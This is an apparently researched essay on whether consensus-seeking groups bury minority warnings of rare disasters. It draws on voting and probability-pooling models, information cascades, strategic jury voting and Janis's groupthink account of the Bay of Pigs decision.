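# Does consensus-seeking deliberation bury minority warnings about rare catastrophes?

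## What counts as a minority warning, and where one can be lost

Juries, treaty conferences, standards bodies and expert panels often decide by consensus, which means roughly that they talk until they reach a position that everyone, or nearly everyone, can accept. Suppose twelve people have to agree on a report about a large engineering project, and one thinks the project could end in disaster. The other eleven think the danger is too small to mention. The dissenter may keep quiet, or may argue at length and get only a brief mention deep in the report. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and accident investigators have used very different methods to ask whether groups like this give the dissenter's warning less weight than the evidence for it deserves, and whether another procedure would do better.

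### Consensus and command

A consensus process aims for a position that all or nearly all members can accept. Groups run it in several ways. Unanimity requires every member to say yes, while a supermajority rule requires a large share, such as two-thirds, to do so. Under a no-objection rule, silence is enough. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, notes that a World Trade Organization decision passes if no member present formally objects, so any of the 166 members can stop it. In other groups, members must approve a text together, and their disagreements become disputes over its wording.

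Whether a doubter can block a proposal by abstaining depends on the voting rule. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2015) study a rule under which a proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and no more than a set number of members abstain. If that number is zero, the rule is unanimity, and a worried member who abstains blocks the proposal. If it equals the size of the whole group, abstentions never count, so abstaining does not block the proposal. This is the no-objection rule.

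Often somebody also has to judge whether an objection is big enough to matter. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) reproduces the definition used by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which requires that there be no sustained opposition by "any important part of the concerned interests". A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Under this definition, one engineer out of twelve may or may not count as an important part. At meetings on environmental treaties, the presiding officer decides, partly from a subjective sense of the views in the room, according to InforMEA, a United Nations information service.

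The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has an unusually demanding rule for handling objections. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the IETF settles for "rough consensus" because requiring full consensus would let one persistent objector block everything. The chair of a working group may go ahead over an objection only after the group has really considered it and can give the objector a reason for going ahead. On this account, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if nobody has answered the five objectors.

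Command differs from consensus in that a superior can overrule a subordinate without persuading anyone. *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules*, from the Harvard Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program, gives the examples of a judge, a sovereign or a chair who selects the outcome. When a manager overrules an engineer who predicts an explosion, that is evidence about hierarchy and only weak evidence about consensus. Real organisations mix the two. For example, the emergency committee that advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on outbreaks deliberates as a group, and then the Director-General decides.

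Citizens' assemblies, of which citizens' juries are one form, also aim at agreement. An assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations to a public authority. The OECD describes the aim as a proposal that a large proportion of members "can at least live with". Members may vote as a step towards that proposal or as a fallback.

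An alignment assembly is a public-input process, often online, whose organisers want the results to inform how AI is built or governed. The Collective Intelligence Project's page *Alignment Assemblies* lists a 2023 pilot with OpenAI, on which language model risks most concern the US public, and another with Anthropic, on the principles an AI system should follow. The Project took no money from either company and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*.

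### The warning, the risk and the default

A minority warning is a claim by one or a few members that a course of action carries a risk of disaster which most of the group thinks negligible. A member who warns that a bridge will collapse in a gale is making a claim about the world that other people can at least partly check, whereas one who wants a cheaper or better-looking bridge is expressing a preference. Resnick wants chairs to separate these two kinds of objection by asking whether anyone cannot live with an option, and why, instead of asking whether everyone is happy with it.

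The disaster in question is a tail risk, an outcome with a small probability and a very large loss. Rajan (2005), then research director of the International Monetary Fund, gave an example to a meeting of central bankers in *The Greenspan Era*. An investment manager sells guarantees against a borrower's default, collects the premiums, and appears to beat the competition at no extra risk until the borrower defaults. Rajan's point was that a long calm is poor evidence of safety with such a risk. A project with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years unharmed, so ten quiet years do little to settle a disagreement between someone who puts the yearly risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at zero.

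When a group must be unanimous, the default outcome if it cannot agree determines who holds the veto. If a project needs approval from all twelve members of a panel, a lone objector can stop it. But if the project goes ahead unless all twelve sign a warning, a lone optimist can block the warning, even if the other eleven members are frightened.

Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, uses smoking in a camp governed by consensus to show that the default rule determines who can block whom. If campers may do anything until everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can block a smoking ban. If second-hand smoke counts as a harm, and harmful acts need everyone's permission, one non-smoker can block smoking. Supermajority rules also favour the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, give the example of five voters under a two-thirds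 rule. If three want a change and two do not, nothing changes, and the result is the same if their preferences are reversed. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, concluded that doing nothing is also a policy, and that no structure can give every person a right of consent to whatever happens.

Records of Antarctic Treaty meetings are at least consistent with this lean towards existing arrangements. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) compared 366 proposals submitted since 1991 to these meetings, where each of the governing states can block a measure. Within the same meeting, the states adopted 80 per cent of proposals to revise an existing arrangement and 38 per cent of proposals for something new. In 2025 they adopted a revised management plan for one emperor penguin colony but still disagreed about special protection for the species. New proposals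 may be harder to accept for reasons unrelated to vetoes. The states also deferred them, or agreed to them without a formal instrument, more often than they recorded a failure to agree, though deferral can be as bad as refusal when someone is warning of a fast-moving danger.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to advise on whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. WHO (2020) stated that the members held divergent views, and it did not declare an emergency. The committee's chair told the press that half of the members had wanted a declaration, according to Down To Earth's report *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Because this was half the committee rather than a minority, the effect of making no declaration by default is easier to see. An evenly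 split committee had the same formal result as one that saw no emergency. The members did agree that the situation was urgent, and they asked for an intermediate level of alert because the only existing options were to declare an emergency or not. WHO declared the emergency a week later, after the committee met again (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations*, 2020).

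### The five stages of loss

Between one member's private worry and a change of plan, a warning can fail at five points.

1. It goes unspoken. In a survey of clinic staff by Niederhauser and Schwappach (2022), in *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, 41 per cent had kept a specific safety concern to themselves at least once in four weeks.
2. Someone speaks and nobody discusses it. Resnick imagines a working group in which a few participants object that a new protocol will congest the network, and the mailing list stays silent.
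3. The group outvotes it or averages it away. A panel publishes its median estimate of the danger, and the twelfth member's "one in ten" leaves no trace in the number.
4. The report leaves it out. WHO's statement of January 2020 mentioned divergent views, but the fact that half the committee wanted to declare an emergency came out only at the press conference.
5. The report records it and nobody acts. Rajan said in 2005 that changes in finance might have raised the still small chance of "a catastrophic meltdown", and the text of the speech was public for three years before the banking crisis of 2008.

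The stages affect one another. Niederhauser and Schwappach received answers from 471 staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics, about a third of those eligible, so the percentages are rough. Most respondents had also spoken up at least once in the same four weeks. The most common reason given for holding back, cited by 38 per cent, was that speaking up would be ineffective. People who have seen earlier warnings have no effect have less reason to voice the next one, and an observer who looks only at what was said in the meeting won't notice that a warning was withheld.

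A member may also have a veto and choose not to use it. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto. A member who would gain from blocking still stands aside when

0 < G ≤ βL,

where G is the immediate gain from a veto compared with standing aside, L is what the veto would cost in later dealings with the group, and β is the weight the member puts on the next round. An expert who hopes for a seat on the next panel has a large L. The two researchers assume these payoffs and do not estimate them, so the model shows how a worried member could let something pass and leaves open how often it happens.

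Afterwards the record may look the same whether the member was content or gave up. Resnick describes an objector who still thinks a plan deeply flawed but runs out of energy and says "Forget it, do what you want". The chair then mistakes the objector for a convert. Van Elteren and Kleshnina calculate how little can be inferred from the minutes. If the minutes of 100 adopted decisions record somebody standing aside in 10, and active support from every member who responded in 30, then the share that at least one member merely let pass is between 10 and 70 per cent. If the minutes record only that each decision passed, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

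Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, in *The consensus paradox*, argue that after a group agrees, its members stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones and become more afraid to deviate. They argue that this risk grows as the agreement nears full consensus. They present this as a hypothesis and propose study designs to test it. If they are right, a group that has agreed to dismiss a warning will be less able to reconsider it when new evidence arrives.

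### When a discount is an error

Some warnings deserve little weight, so it is reasonable for decision makers to ask a lone expert who else agrees. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official and co-author of a book on ignored prophets of disaster, complained about this response at a talk covered by MIT News. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018), who picks companies for a living, objected to the book's example of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. The blogger wrote that thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about companies, and that it is too hard to tell the prescient ones from the mistaken ones.

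Being right once does not separate them either. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, and they find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal predict them more often. This is a reason to doubt a member who announces that the bridge will fall, but much less of a reason to doubt one who puts the chance at 2 per cent and can say where the figure comes from, because that is not an extreme prediction.

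Suppose one in twenty of the lone warnings a group hears would come true if ignored. If the group knows nothing else about a new warning, it is right to treat it as a 5 per cent chance of disaster. It can then think the warner is probably wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no risk. Whether it should stop the project depends on the stakes. If stopping costs 1 million and the disaster would cost 100 million, the expected loss from going on is 5 million, so the group should stop even though the warning is probably wrong. If the disaster would cost only 10 million, the expected loss is half a million, so the group should carry on.

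Showing systematic discounting therefore requires two comparisons. Let *e* be the probability of disaster supported by all the evidence, including the warner's. Let *c* be the probability implied by the group's report or decision. Let *a* be the probability that the same people, with the same evidence, would produce by another procedure (independent votes, averaged estimates or a single decision maker). Consensus processes systematically discount minority warnings if, over many cases, *c* tends to fall below both *e* and *a*. If *c* is below *e* but no lower than *a*, the members underestimate rare dangers however they decide, so the consensus process is not the cause. If *c* is below *a* but matches *e*, the other procedure overestimates the danger and the discussion has corrected the error.

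Finding *c* takes some inference, because few reports put a number on a danger that most of their signatories dismiss. Finding *e* is harder, because nobody can look up the true chance that a particular dam will fail. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated a temperature while seeing one another's estimates. The researchers knew the temperature, so they could count a "harmful consensus" whenever a participant was on average within 5 degrees of the others and at least 5 degrees from the truth. This happened in 8 of 196 observations in the control condition. Studies of rare disasters need a substitute for the true chance. Some use a task whose answer the experimenter has fixed, and others score a long run of forecasts against events. Accident inquiries have only one case, and everyone involved already knows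 which warning came true.

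## Theory: how averaging and voting rules treat a small chance of disaster

A mathematical modeller sets the true chance of disaster and can assume that every group member speaks frankly and listens carefully. If a warning still disappears, the cause is the averaging formula or the voting rule.

### Three ways to combine twelve opinions

In the panel of twelve, eleven members put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 20 per cent. The disaster would cost 10,000 units, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 50. To weigh the precaution against the risk, the panel needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one.

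The median is the middle estimate. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by twelve. The geometric mean of the odds converts each probability into odds (0.1 per cent becomes 1 to 999, and 20 per cent becomes 1 to 4), takes the twelfth root of their product, and converts the result back into a probability.

| Pooling rule | Pooled chance | Expected loss | Take the precaution? | Members at 20% needed before the answer is yes |
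|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 10 | No | 6 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | 16 | No | 4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.76% | 176 | Yes | 1 |

The precaution is worth buying once the pooled chance of disaster reaches 0.5 per cent. Under the arithmetic mean, an estimate of 4.9 per cent from the lone dissenter is enough to reach that threshold. Under the geometric mean, the dissenter would have to be 99.9996 per cent sure, and under the median no estimate would be high enough.

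The case for the median goes back to the statistician Francis Galton. According to the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, his 1907 paper considered juries assessing damages and committees settling on a sum of money, where each member ought to have equal authority. A majority will reject any figure other than the median as too high or too low. The average, Galton wrote, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the same biography). On the panel, eleven members would vote down 1.76 per cent as too high. But the median limits the influence of a member with an extreme estimate even when that member is the one engineer who has read the test results.

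An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the arithmetic mean. If one adviser has roughly the right model and nobody can tell which, the panel should give each a one-in-twelve chance of being that adviser, which gives an average of 1.76 per cent. The essay also points out that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so one unreliable member can move the average of many estimates only a little, whereas odds have no such limit. This matters for warnings because the unreliable member may be an overconfident optimist. If one of the eleven reassured members says "one in a billion" instead of 0.1 per cent, the geometric mean falls from 0.16 to 0.05 per cent, while the arithmetic mean barely changes.

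One extreme estimate can still dominate the arithmetic mean when all the others are tiny. The dissenter supplies about 95 per cent of the panel's 1.76. A commenter on the essay objects with a lottery example: nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, a tenth says 1 in 10, and the average of about 1 in 100 makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter answers with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Both examples have the same ten estimates, so a formula that uses only the estimates cannot distinguish the two cases.

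Philosophers disagree about what justifies averaging a group's probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give two accuracy arguments for averaging, with equal or unequal weights. First, if a group adopts a probability that is not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. Second, the plain average has a smaller squared error than you would expect from a member picked at random, unless all the members agree. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, hold instead that this kind of averaging may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking evidence. They think multiplying opinions together may be justified on evidential grounds, depending on the information behind the opinions.

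An advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after updating on new evidence, provided everyone agrees on how strongly that evidence bears on the question. The arithmetic mean with fixed weights lacks this property, but Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that it should have it. They imagine two racegoers, one who thought a horse had probably won yesterday and one who thought it had probably lost. When both learn that it won, the first deserves more weight in predicting today's race. For the pooled opinion to update properly, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to the evidence. Suppose the panel's dissenter had put the chance of a near miss this year at 50 per cent and the other eleven had put it at 5 per cent. If the near miss happens, the dissenter's weight should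 rise from 8 to 48 per cent.

The result depends most on how the eleven reached their opinion. Suppose all twelve members began at 1 per cent and changed their minds after looking into the project. If each found independent evidence, the panel should multiply the strengths of all twelve findings together, which puts the chance of disaster at about two in a trillion. Even the geometric mean then gives the warning far too much weight. If the eleven all read the same reassuring report, the panel has only two findings to combine, and the chance is 2.4 per cent. The expected loss is then 242, well above the price of the precaution.

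A panel can also report every member's probability, or the whole range from lowest to highest, under rules that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss. Here the range would be a chance of 0.1 to 20 per cent and an expected loss of 10 to 2,000. This preserves the warning, but a decision maker cannot tell from the range whether to spend the 50. It also gives power to anyone willing to state an extreme view, because one unsupported estimate can widen the range until it is almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge this problem and find no settled way of discounting such a member.

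Track records are of limited help in choosing an averaging rule for rare disasters. A commenter on the online essay reports that medians and averaged log odds consistently beat averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. But if the true chance of disaster is 1.76 per cent, a forecast of 0.16 per cent worsens the expected squared-error score by less than 0.0003, even though it would lead the panel to skip the precaution. Such an error would matter even more in aggregated forecasts of human extinction.

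### How many warnings should raise the alarm

Many groups never ask members for probabilities. Members either warn or stay silent, and the group acts if the number of warnings reaches a quota. The best quota follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Let *p* be the chance of disaster before anyone speaks. Each of *n* members warns with probability *s* if disaster is coming (the detection rate) and with probability *f* if it is not (the false-alarm rate), independently of the others. The odds of disaster start at p/(1−p). Each warning multiplies them by s/f, and each silence multiplies them by (1−s)/(1−f). After *k* warnings the odds are therefore

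p/(1−p) × (s/f)^k × ((1−s)/(1−f))^(n−k).

Let *L* be the loss from a missed disaster and *C* the cost of a false alarm. The group should act when these odds are at least C/L. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the rule: act if

k ln(s/f) + (n−k) ln((1−s)/(1−f)) ≥ ln(C(1−p)/(Lp)).

Suppose twelve members each detect 60 per cent of coming disasters and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and the prior chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The left side becomes 2.60k − 9.73. If a missed disaster is only as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 4.60 and the best quota is six. If it is 100 times as bad, the best quota is four, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, three. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the optimal rule for a general version of this problem. *Are qualified majority rules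 special?* works out the best special majority from the group's size, its members' ability and its initial bias towards the status quo.

Other quotas perform as follows with the same twelve members.

| Warnings needed | Disasters caught | False alarms when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all must approve the project) | 99.998% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 84% | 0.05% |
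| 7 (simple majority) | 67% | 0.005% |
| 12 (all must sign the warning) | 0.2% | about 1 in a trillion |

The table shows the effect of each default under unanimity. If everyone must sign the warning, the panel misses 998 of 1,000 disasters, although each member alone would catch 600. If everyone must approve the project, the panel misses almost no disasters but stops most safe projects.

A lone warning counts for less under this formula than it did in the pooling example. With these members, one warning and eleven silences lower the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to about 1 in 123,000. Twelve people who each raise a false alarm a tenth of the time will produce an average of 1.2 warnings on a safe day, so a single warning is normal and the eleven silences are evidence of safety. But if the eleven never looked, their silence carries no information, and the one warning raises the chance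 of disaster to 5.7 per cent.

It also fails if members dislike raising alarms. Suppose each speaks up for only 20 per cent of coming disasters and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. One warning and eleven silences now raise the chance of disaster from 1 to 1.9 per cent, and if the disaster is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best quota is one warning. To judge how much weight a single objection deserves, a chair therefore has to know how readily the others would have objected.

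Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, reach a related result for animals and people deciding whether a predator or a disease is present. In a large group, the quorum, as a share of members, should lie between the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. A simple majority therefore works only if the false-alarm rate is below 50 per cent and the detection rate is above it. Suppose ten doctors read a scan independently, and each spots 40 per cent of tumours and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of healthy patients. At least six of the ten will agree on a tumour in only 17 per cent of the patients who have one. Acting on three or more reports catches 83 per cent of tumours and recalls about 1 per cent of healthy patients. Under majority rule, adding more doctors causes more misses, because the share who spot a tumour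 gets closer to 40 per cent, which is less than a majority.

Marshall and colleagues also let each individual choose how readily to raise the alarm, given the stakes. Where danger is rare or false alarms are very harmful, individuals raise the alarm less readily, so the group should act even when less than a majority do so. The formula above instead raises the quota when false alarms are more harmful, because it holds the members' behaviour fixed. In the biologists' model, the members have already allowed for that harm, so a high quota would count it twice.

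Real groups use quorums. Marshall and colleagues cite African wild dogs, whose collective decisions involve sneezes and a variable threshold, and people who adjusted their thresholds in a simulated predator-detection task. Animals may use quorums for other reasons. Sumpter and Pratt (2009), in *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, argue that animals help their group trade speed against accuracy when they become much more likely to join in once enough others have acted.

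Giving every member an equal vote is a further simplification. *Are two better than one* cites a result by Shapley and Grofman and by Nitzan and Paroush that a member who is right with probability *r* should get a weight proportional to ln(r/(1−r)). Under this rule, a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time outvotes seven colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A committee with equal votes can therefore overrule a sound warning, even if it uses the quota that would be best for equally skilled members.

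### What breaks the quota

The most important assumption is that members' judgements are independent. If twelve independent members stay silent, the chance of disaster falls from 1 per cent to about six in ten million. If all twelve rely on the same gauge, their silence is only as much evidence as one member's silence, and the chance falls only to 0.45 per cent. At that level, if a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the panel should take the precaution even though nobody has warned of disaster.

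Shared expert advice can create this dependence among people who would otherwise judge separately. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, gave every member of a laboratory committee a private clue and a public "expert" clue. The expert clue was more accurate than any one private clue but less accurate than all the private clues combined. The committees mostly followed the expert. Committees of seven did about as well as those without an expert, but committees of fifteen did significantly worse. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest showing the expert's opinion to only some of the members.

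A unanimous vote is suspicious if members may have been bribed or pressured into agreeing. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. When all the judges vote to convict, it is hard to tell whether they are honest and the evidence is overwhelming or whether they have been corrupted, and a dissenting vote is a sign that the court is still independent. A safety panel that agrees on everything raises a milder form of the same doubt.

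A member who warns at every meeting has equal detection and false-alarm rates, so ln(s/f) is zero and the warning should be given no weight. If the group counts it anyway under a quota of three, false alarms rise from 11 to 30 per cent of safe occasions. Members may also warn strategically. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) show that even when people have identical aims, they can rationally vote on their own information only if the quota is the best one. If the panel demands seven warnings when four would be right, a member who understands this may warn on weaker evidence, which would change the detection and false-alarm rates that the calculation assumes.

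The formula also treats each decision as the only one. Over 100 meetings with a 1 per cent risk at each, a quota of three produces about eleven false alarms for every real disaster. If people begin to ignore the alarm, they will stay in the building during a later disaster, and the harm done by a false alarm includes that. A group that counts this harm may find that a false alarm is ten times as harmful as it thought, and the best quota in the example above then rises from three to four.

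### How speaking in turn hides what members know

A group can lose information when its members hear one another before answering. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built the original models of this effect, called an information cascade. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each member has private evidence that is correct 70 per cent of the time. They speak in turn and say only "safe" or "dangerous".

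1. The first member's evidence is reassuring, so the first member says "safe".
2. The second member hears this. With reassuring evidence, the second also says "safe". With worrying evidence, the two findings cancel out and the second tosses a coin.
3. The third member has heard "safe" twice. Even if the third member's own evidence is worrying, the project is now 57 per cent likely to be safe, so the third says "safe".
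4. The fourth member knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever the evidence, so learns nothing from the third answer. The fourth is in the third's position and does the same, and so does everyone after.

Even if the last ten members all hold worrying evidence, the minutes will show twelve people calling the project safe. Each member gives the answer that the available information supports, but the group learns nothing new from the third answer onward. When the project is dangerous, twelve members speaking in turn settle on "safe" about 25 per cent of the time. If they wrote down their answers before hearing any others, and broke ties with a coin toss, they would wrongly choose "safe" about 8 per cent of the time.

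For a rare disaster, the loss can begin with the first speaker. The members in the earlier example detect 60 per cent of disasters and give false alarms 10 per cent of the time. If the prior chance of disaster is 1 per cent, a member who privately sees a warning sign should raise it to 5.7 per cent. Asked whether the project will fail, that member would truthfully answer "no". Even if all twelve saw a warning sign, each would answer "no", although their combined evidence would make disaster nearly certain. If the chair asked for probabilities or for the evidence itself, the first few answers would reveal the problem.

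Kawamura and Vlaseros point out that each person's reward in the original models depended only on that person's own choice, whereas committee members share one outcome and may want later speakers to know what they saw. Models of committees that vote in turn therefore have more than one possible result. Everyone may vote on private evidence, in which case the group does well, or later voters may follow earlier ones. Hung and Plott (2001) found some herding in a laboratory test with majority voting. We therefore know from theory that a cascade can happen, but how often it happens has to be measured. Drug advisory committees that changed their voting method make it possible to do so.

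### Unanimity when members vote strategically

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that strategic voting can undermine the protection that a unanimity rule gives innocent defendants by letting one doubtful juror prevent a conviction. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent might reason that their vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. In that case, eleven people have probably seen signs of guilt, which outweigh the juror's one sign of innocence, so the juror votes to convict. But if the others reason the same way, some of them may also be voting to convict despite signs of innocence, and their eleven votes are weaker evidence of guilt than the juror assumed.

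In equilibrium, where no juror gains by changing strategy alone, jurors with doubts sometimes vote to convict. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, each juror's impression is right 70 per cent of the time, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If twelve jurors voted on their impressions and had to be unanimous to convict, they would convict about one in 2 million innocent defendants and acquit nearly 99 per cent of the guilty. When they vote strategically, jurors with doubts vote to convict 82 per cent of the time, and the jury convicts 21 per cent of the innocent and acquits 48 per cent of the guilty. A jury of three strategic voters would convict 14 per cent of the innocent, and this figure rises towards 23 per cent as the jury grows. If twelve jurors voted on their impressions and needed only seven votes to convict, they would convict 4 per cent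 of the innocent and acquit 12 per cent of the guilty.

The jury model also applies to a panel deciding whether to launch a project, with permission to launch in place of conviction and a dangerous project in place of an innocent defendant. Every member has a veto, yet the panel approves 21 per cent of the dangerous projects, because a worried member infers from the others' expected approval that the worry must be mistaken. The first row of the quota table, where one warning stops the project, rests on the assumption that members use the veto whenever they see danger.

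Discussion before the vote weakens the argument. Once the jurors have told one another what they saw, a doubtful juror can infer nothing more from supposing that eleven others would convict, and so has no reason to vote against the evidence as a whole. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defended unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the analysis. The experimental results that Kawamura and Vlaseros review are mixed. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found votes largely consistent with the strategic theory, while Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that deliberation reduced the differences between voting rules. It is less clear whether unanimity encourages frank discussion. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the jury vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

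### Which part of the charge is mathematical

A group loses a minority's warning when it reports the median of its members' estimates, or when a project goes ahead unless most or all members sign a warning. This follows mathematically from the rules, so it happens even when everyone is honest and well informed. Secret ballots counted under the same rules would lose the warning too, so the problem is the number of signatures required and the default of going ahead. A consensus rule that lets one objector stop the project has the opposite problem, because one mistaken objector can block a safe project.

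Whether deliberation buries minority warnings also depends on how group members behave. In a group of twelve, a lone warning deserves little weight if the other eleven examined the danger separately and would have spoken up had they seen a problem. It deserves a good deal more if they all read the same report, followed the first speaker or kept their doubts to themselves. We can calculate how much weight the warning deserves in each case, but we have to observe real groups to learn which cases are common.

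## Groupthink: the case studies and the tests

The best-known observations of real groups come from Irving Janis, a psychologist who studied the records of American foreign-policy disasters to find out why able advisers had approved them. He set out his theory in a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. In *Groupthink*, he uses the word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so strongly that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. People now use the term for almost any bad group decision, but the theory is more specific, and much of it concerns how warnings get lost.

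### The causal chain

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay out the theory as a chain with five links.

1. The conditions are right. The group must be cohesive, meaning that members like one another and value belonging. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the danger, especially when members see little hope of improving on the leader's solution or have recently failed at something.
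2. Members begin to seek agreement for its own sake, which Janis calls concurrence-seeking.
3. Eight symptoms appear.
4. The group works badly. It considers few options, searches poorly for information, does not re-examine its first choice and makes no contingency plans.
5. The decision will probably turn out badly.

The 1972 version of Janis's theory had four conditions: cohesion, insulation, a biased leader and poor procedures. Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that Janis inferred two more, like-mindedness and high stress, from the Watergate cover-up.

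Four of the eight symptoms describe the suppression of a warning. Janis illustrated all four with the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

| Symptom | Janis's example |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected strongly in writing but asked only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Pressure on dissenters | President Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once and did not ask who shared it |
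| "Mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information | Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy, Rusk and the Secretary of Defense held different assumptions about the plan |

The other four are an illusion of invulnerability, a belief in the group's own morality, stereotypes of the enemy, and shared rationalisations. They help explain why a group might dismiss a danger that someone has pointed out. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an intelligence officer told Admiral Kimmel that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they could be sailing round Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu.

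### Who warned Kennedy, and of what

The CIA had trained a small army of Cuban exiles, hoping that their landing would set off an uprising against Fidel Castro. The exiles landed on 17 April 1961. Castro's surviving aircraft sank two of their ships, which carried much of their ammunition, and by the morning of 19 April they had run out, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

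In Janis's account, Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan at a meeting, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. When Kennedy polled the advisers at the most crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger, the one person present who he knew had serious misgivings. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger at a party that the president had made up his mind and said, "Don't push it any further." Schlesinger later described "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus".

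The documents from 1961 support part of this. They also show that Schlesinger's warning reached the president and was hesitant. In February, his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* predicted worldwide protest however well the United States disguised its role. But he conceded that "the drastic decision may have to be made" and proposed luring Castro into attacking someone first. Schlesinger wrote again on 5 April, recalling that Kennedy had asked for his opinion after the previous day's meeting. He opposed the landing, but judged that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off. The State Department published the April memo in the same volume as Lemnitzer's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1961).

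Schlesinger also expected a different disaster from the one that happened. In the memo he predicted a long civil war that might end with the United States sending in the Marines, but the exiles lost in three days. He came closest to predicting the actual failure when he remarked that the evidence for an uprising was inconclusive. By 10 April he was drafting answers for Kennedy to give at press conferences about the invasion.

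Other people had doubts too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wrote in January that the plan did not assure success, and in February that success would depend on local support. At a White House meeting on 18 February, Rusk argued against Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA. Records of the 4 April meeting conflict on Rusk's position. According to General Gray's notes, Rusk opposed the plan, but the State Department's summary says that every adviser except Fulbright supported it. Gray wrote up his notes on 9 May, after the invasion had failed, when people had good reason to remember opposing it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 6 April meeting, Rusk called the plan as good as could be devised when Kennedy asked him directly.

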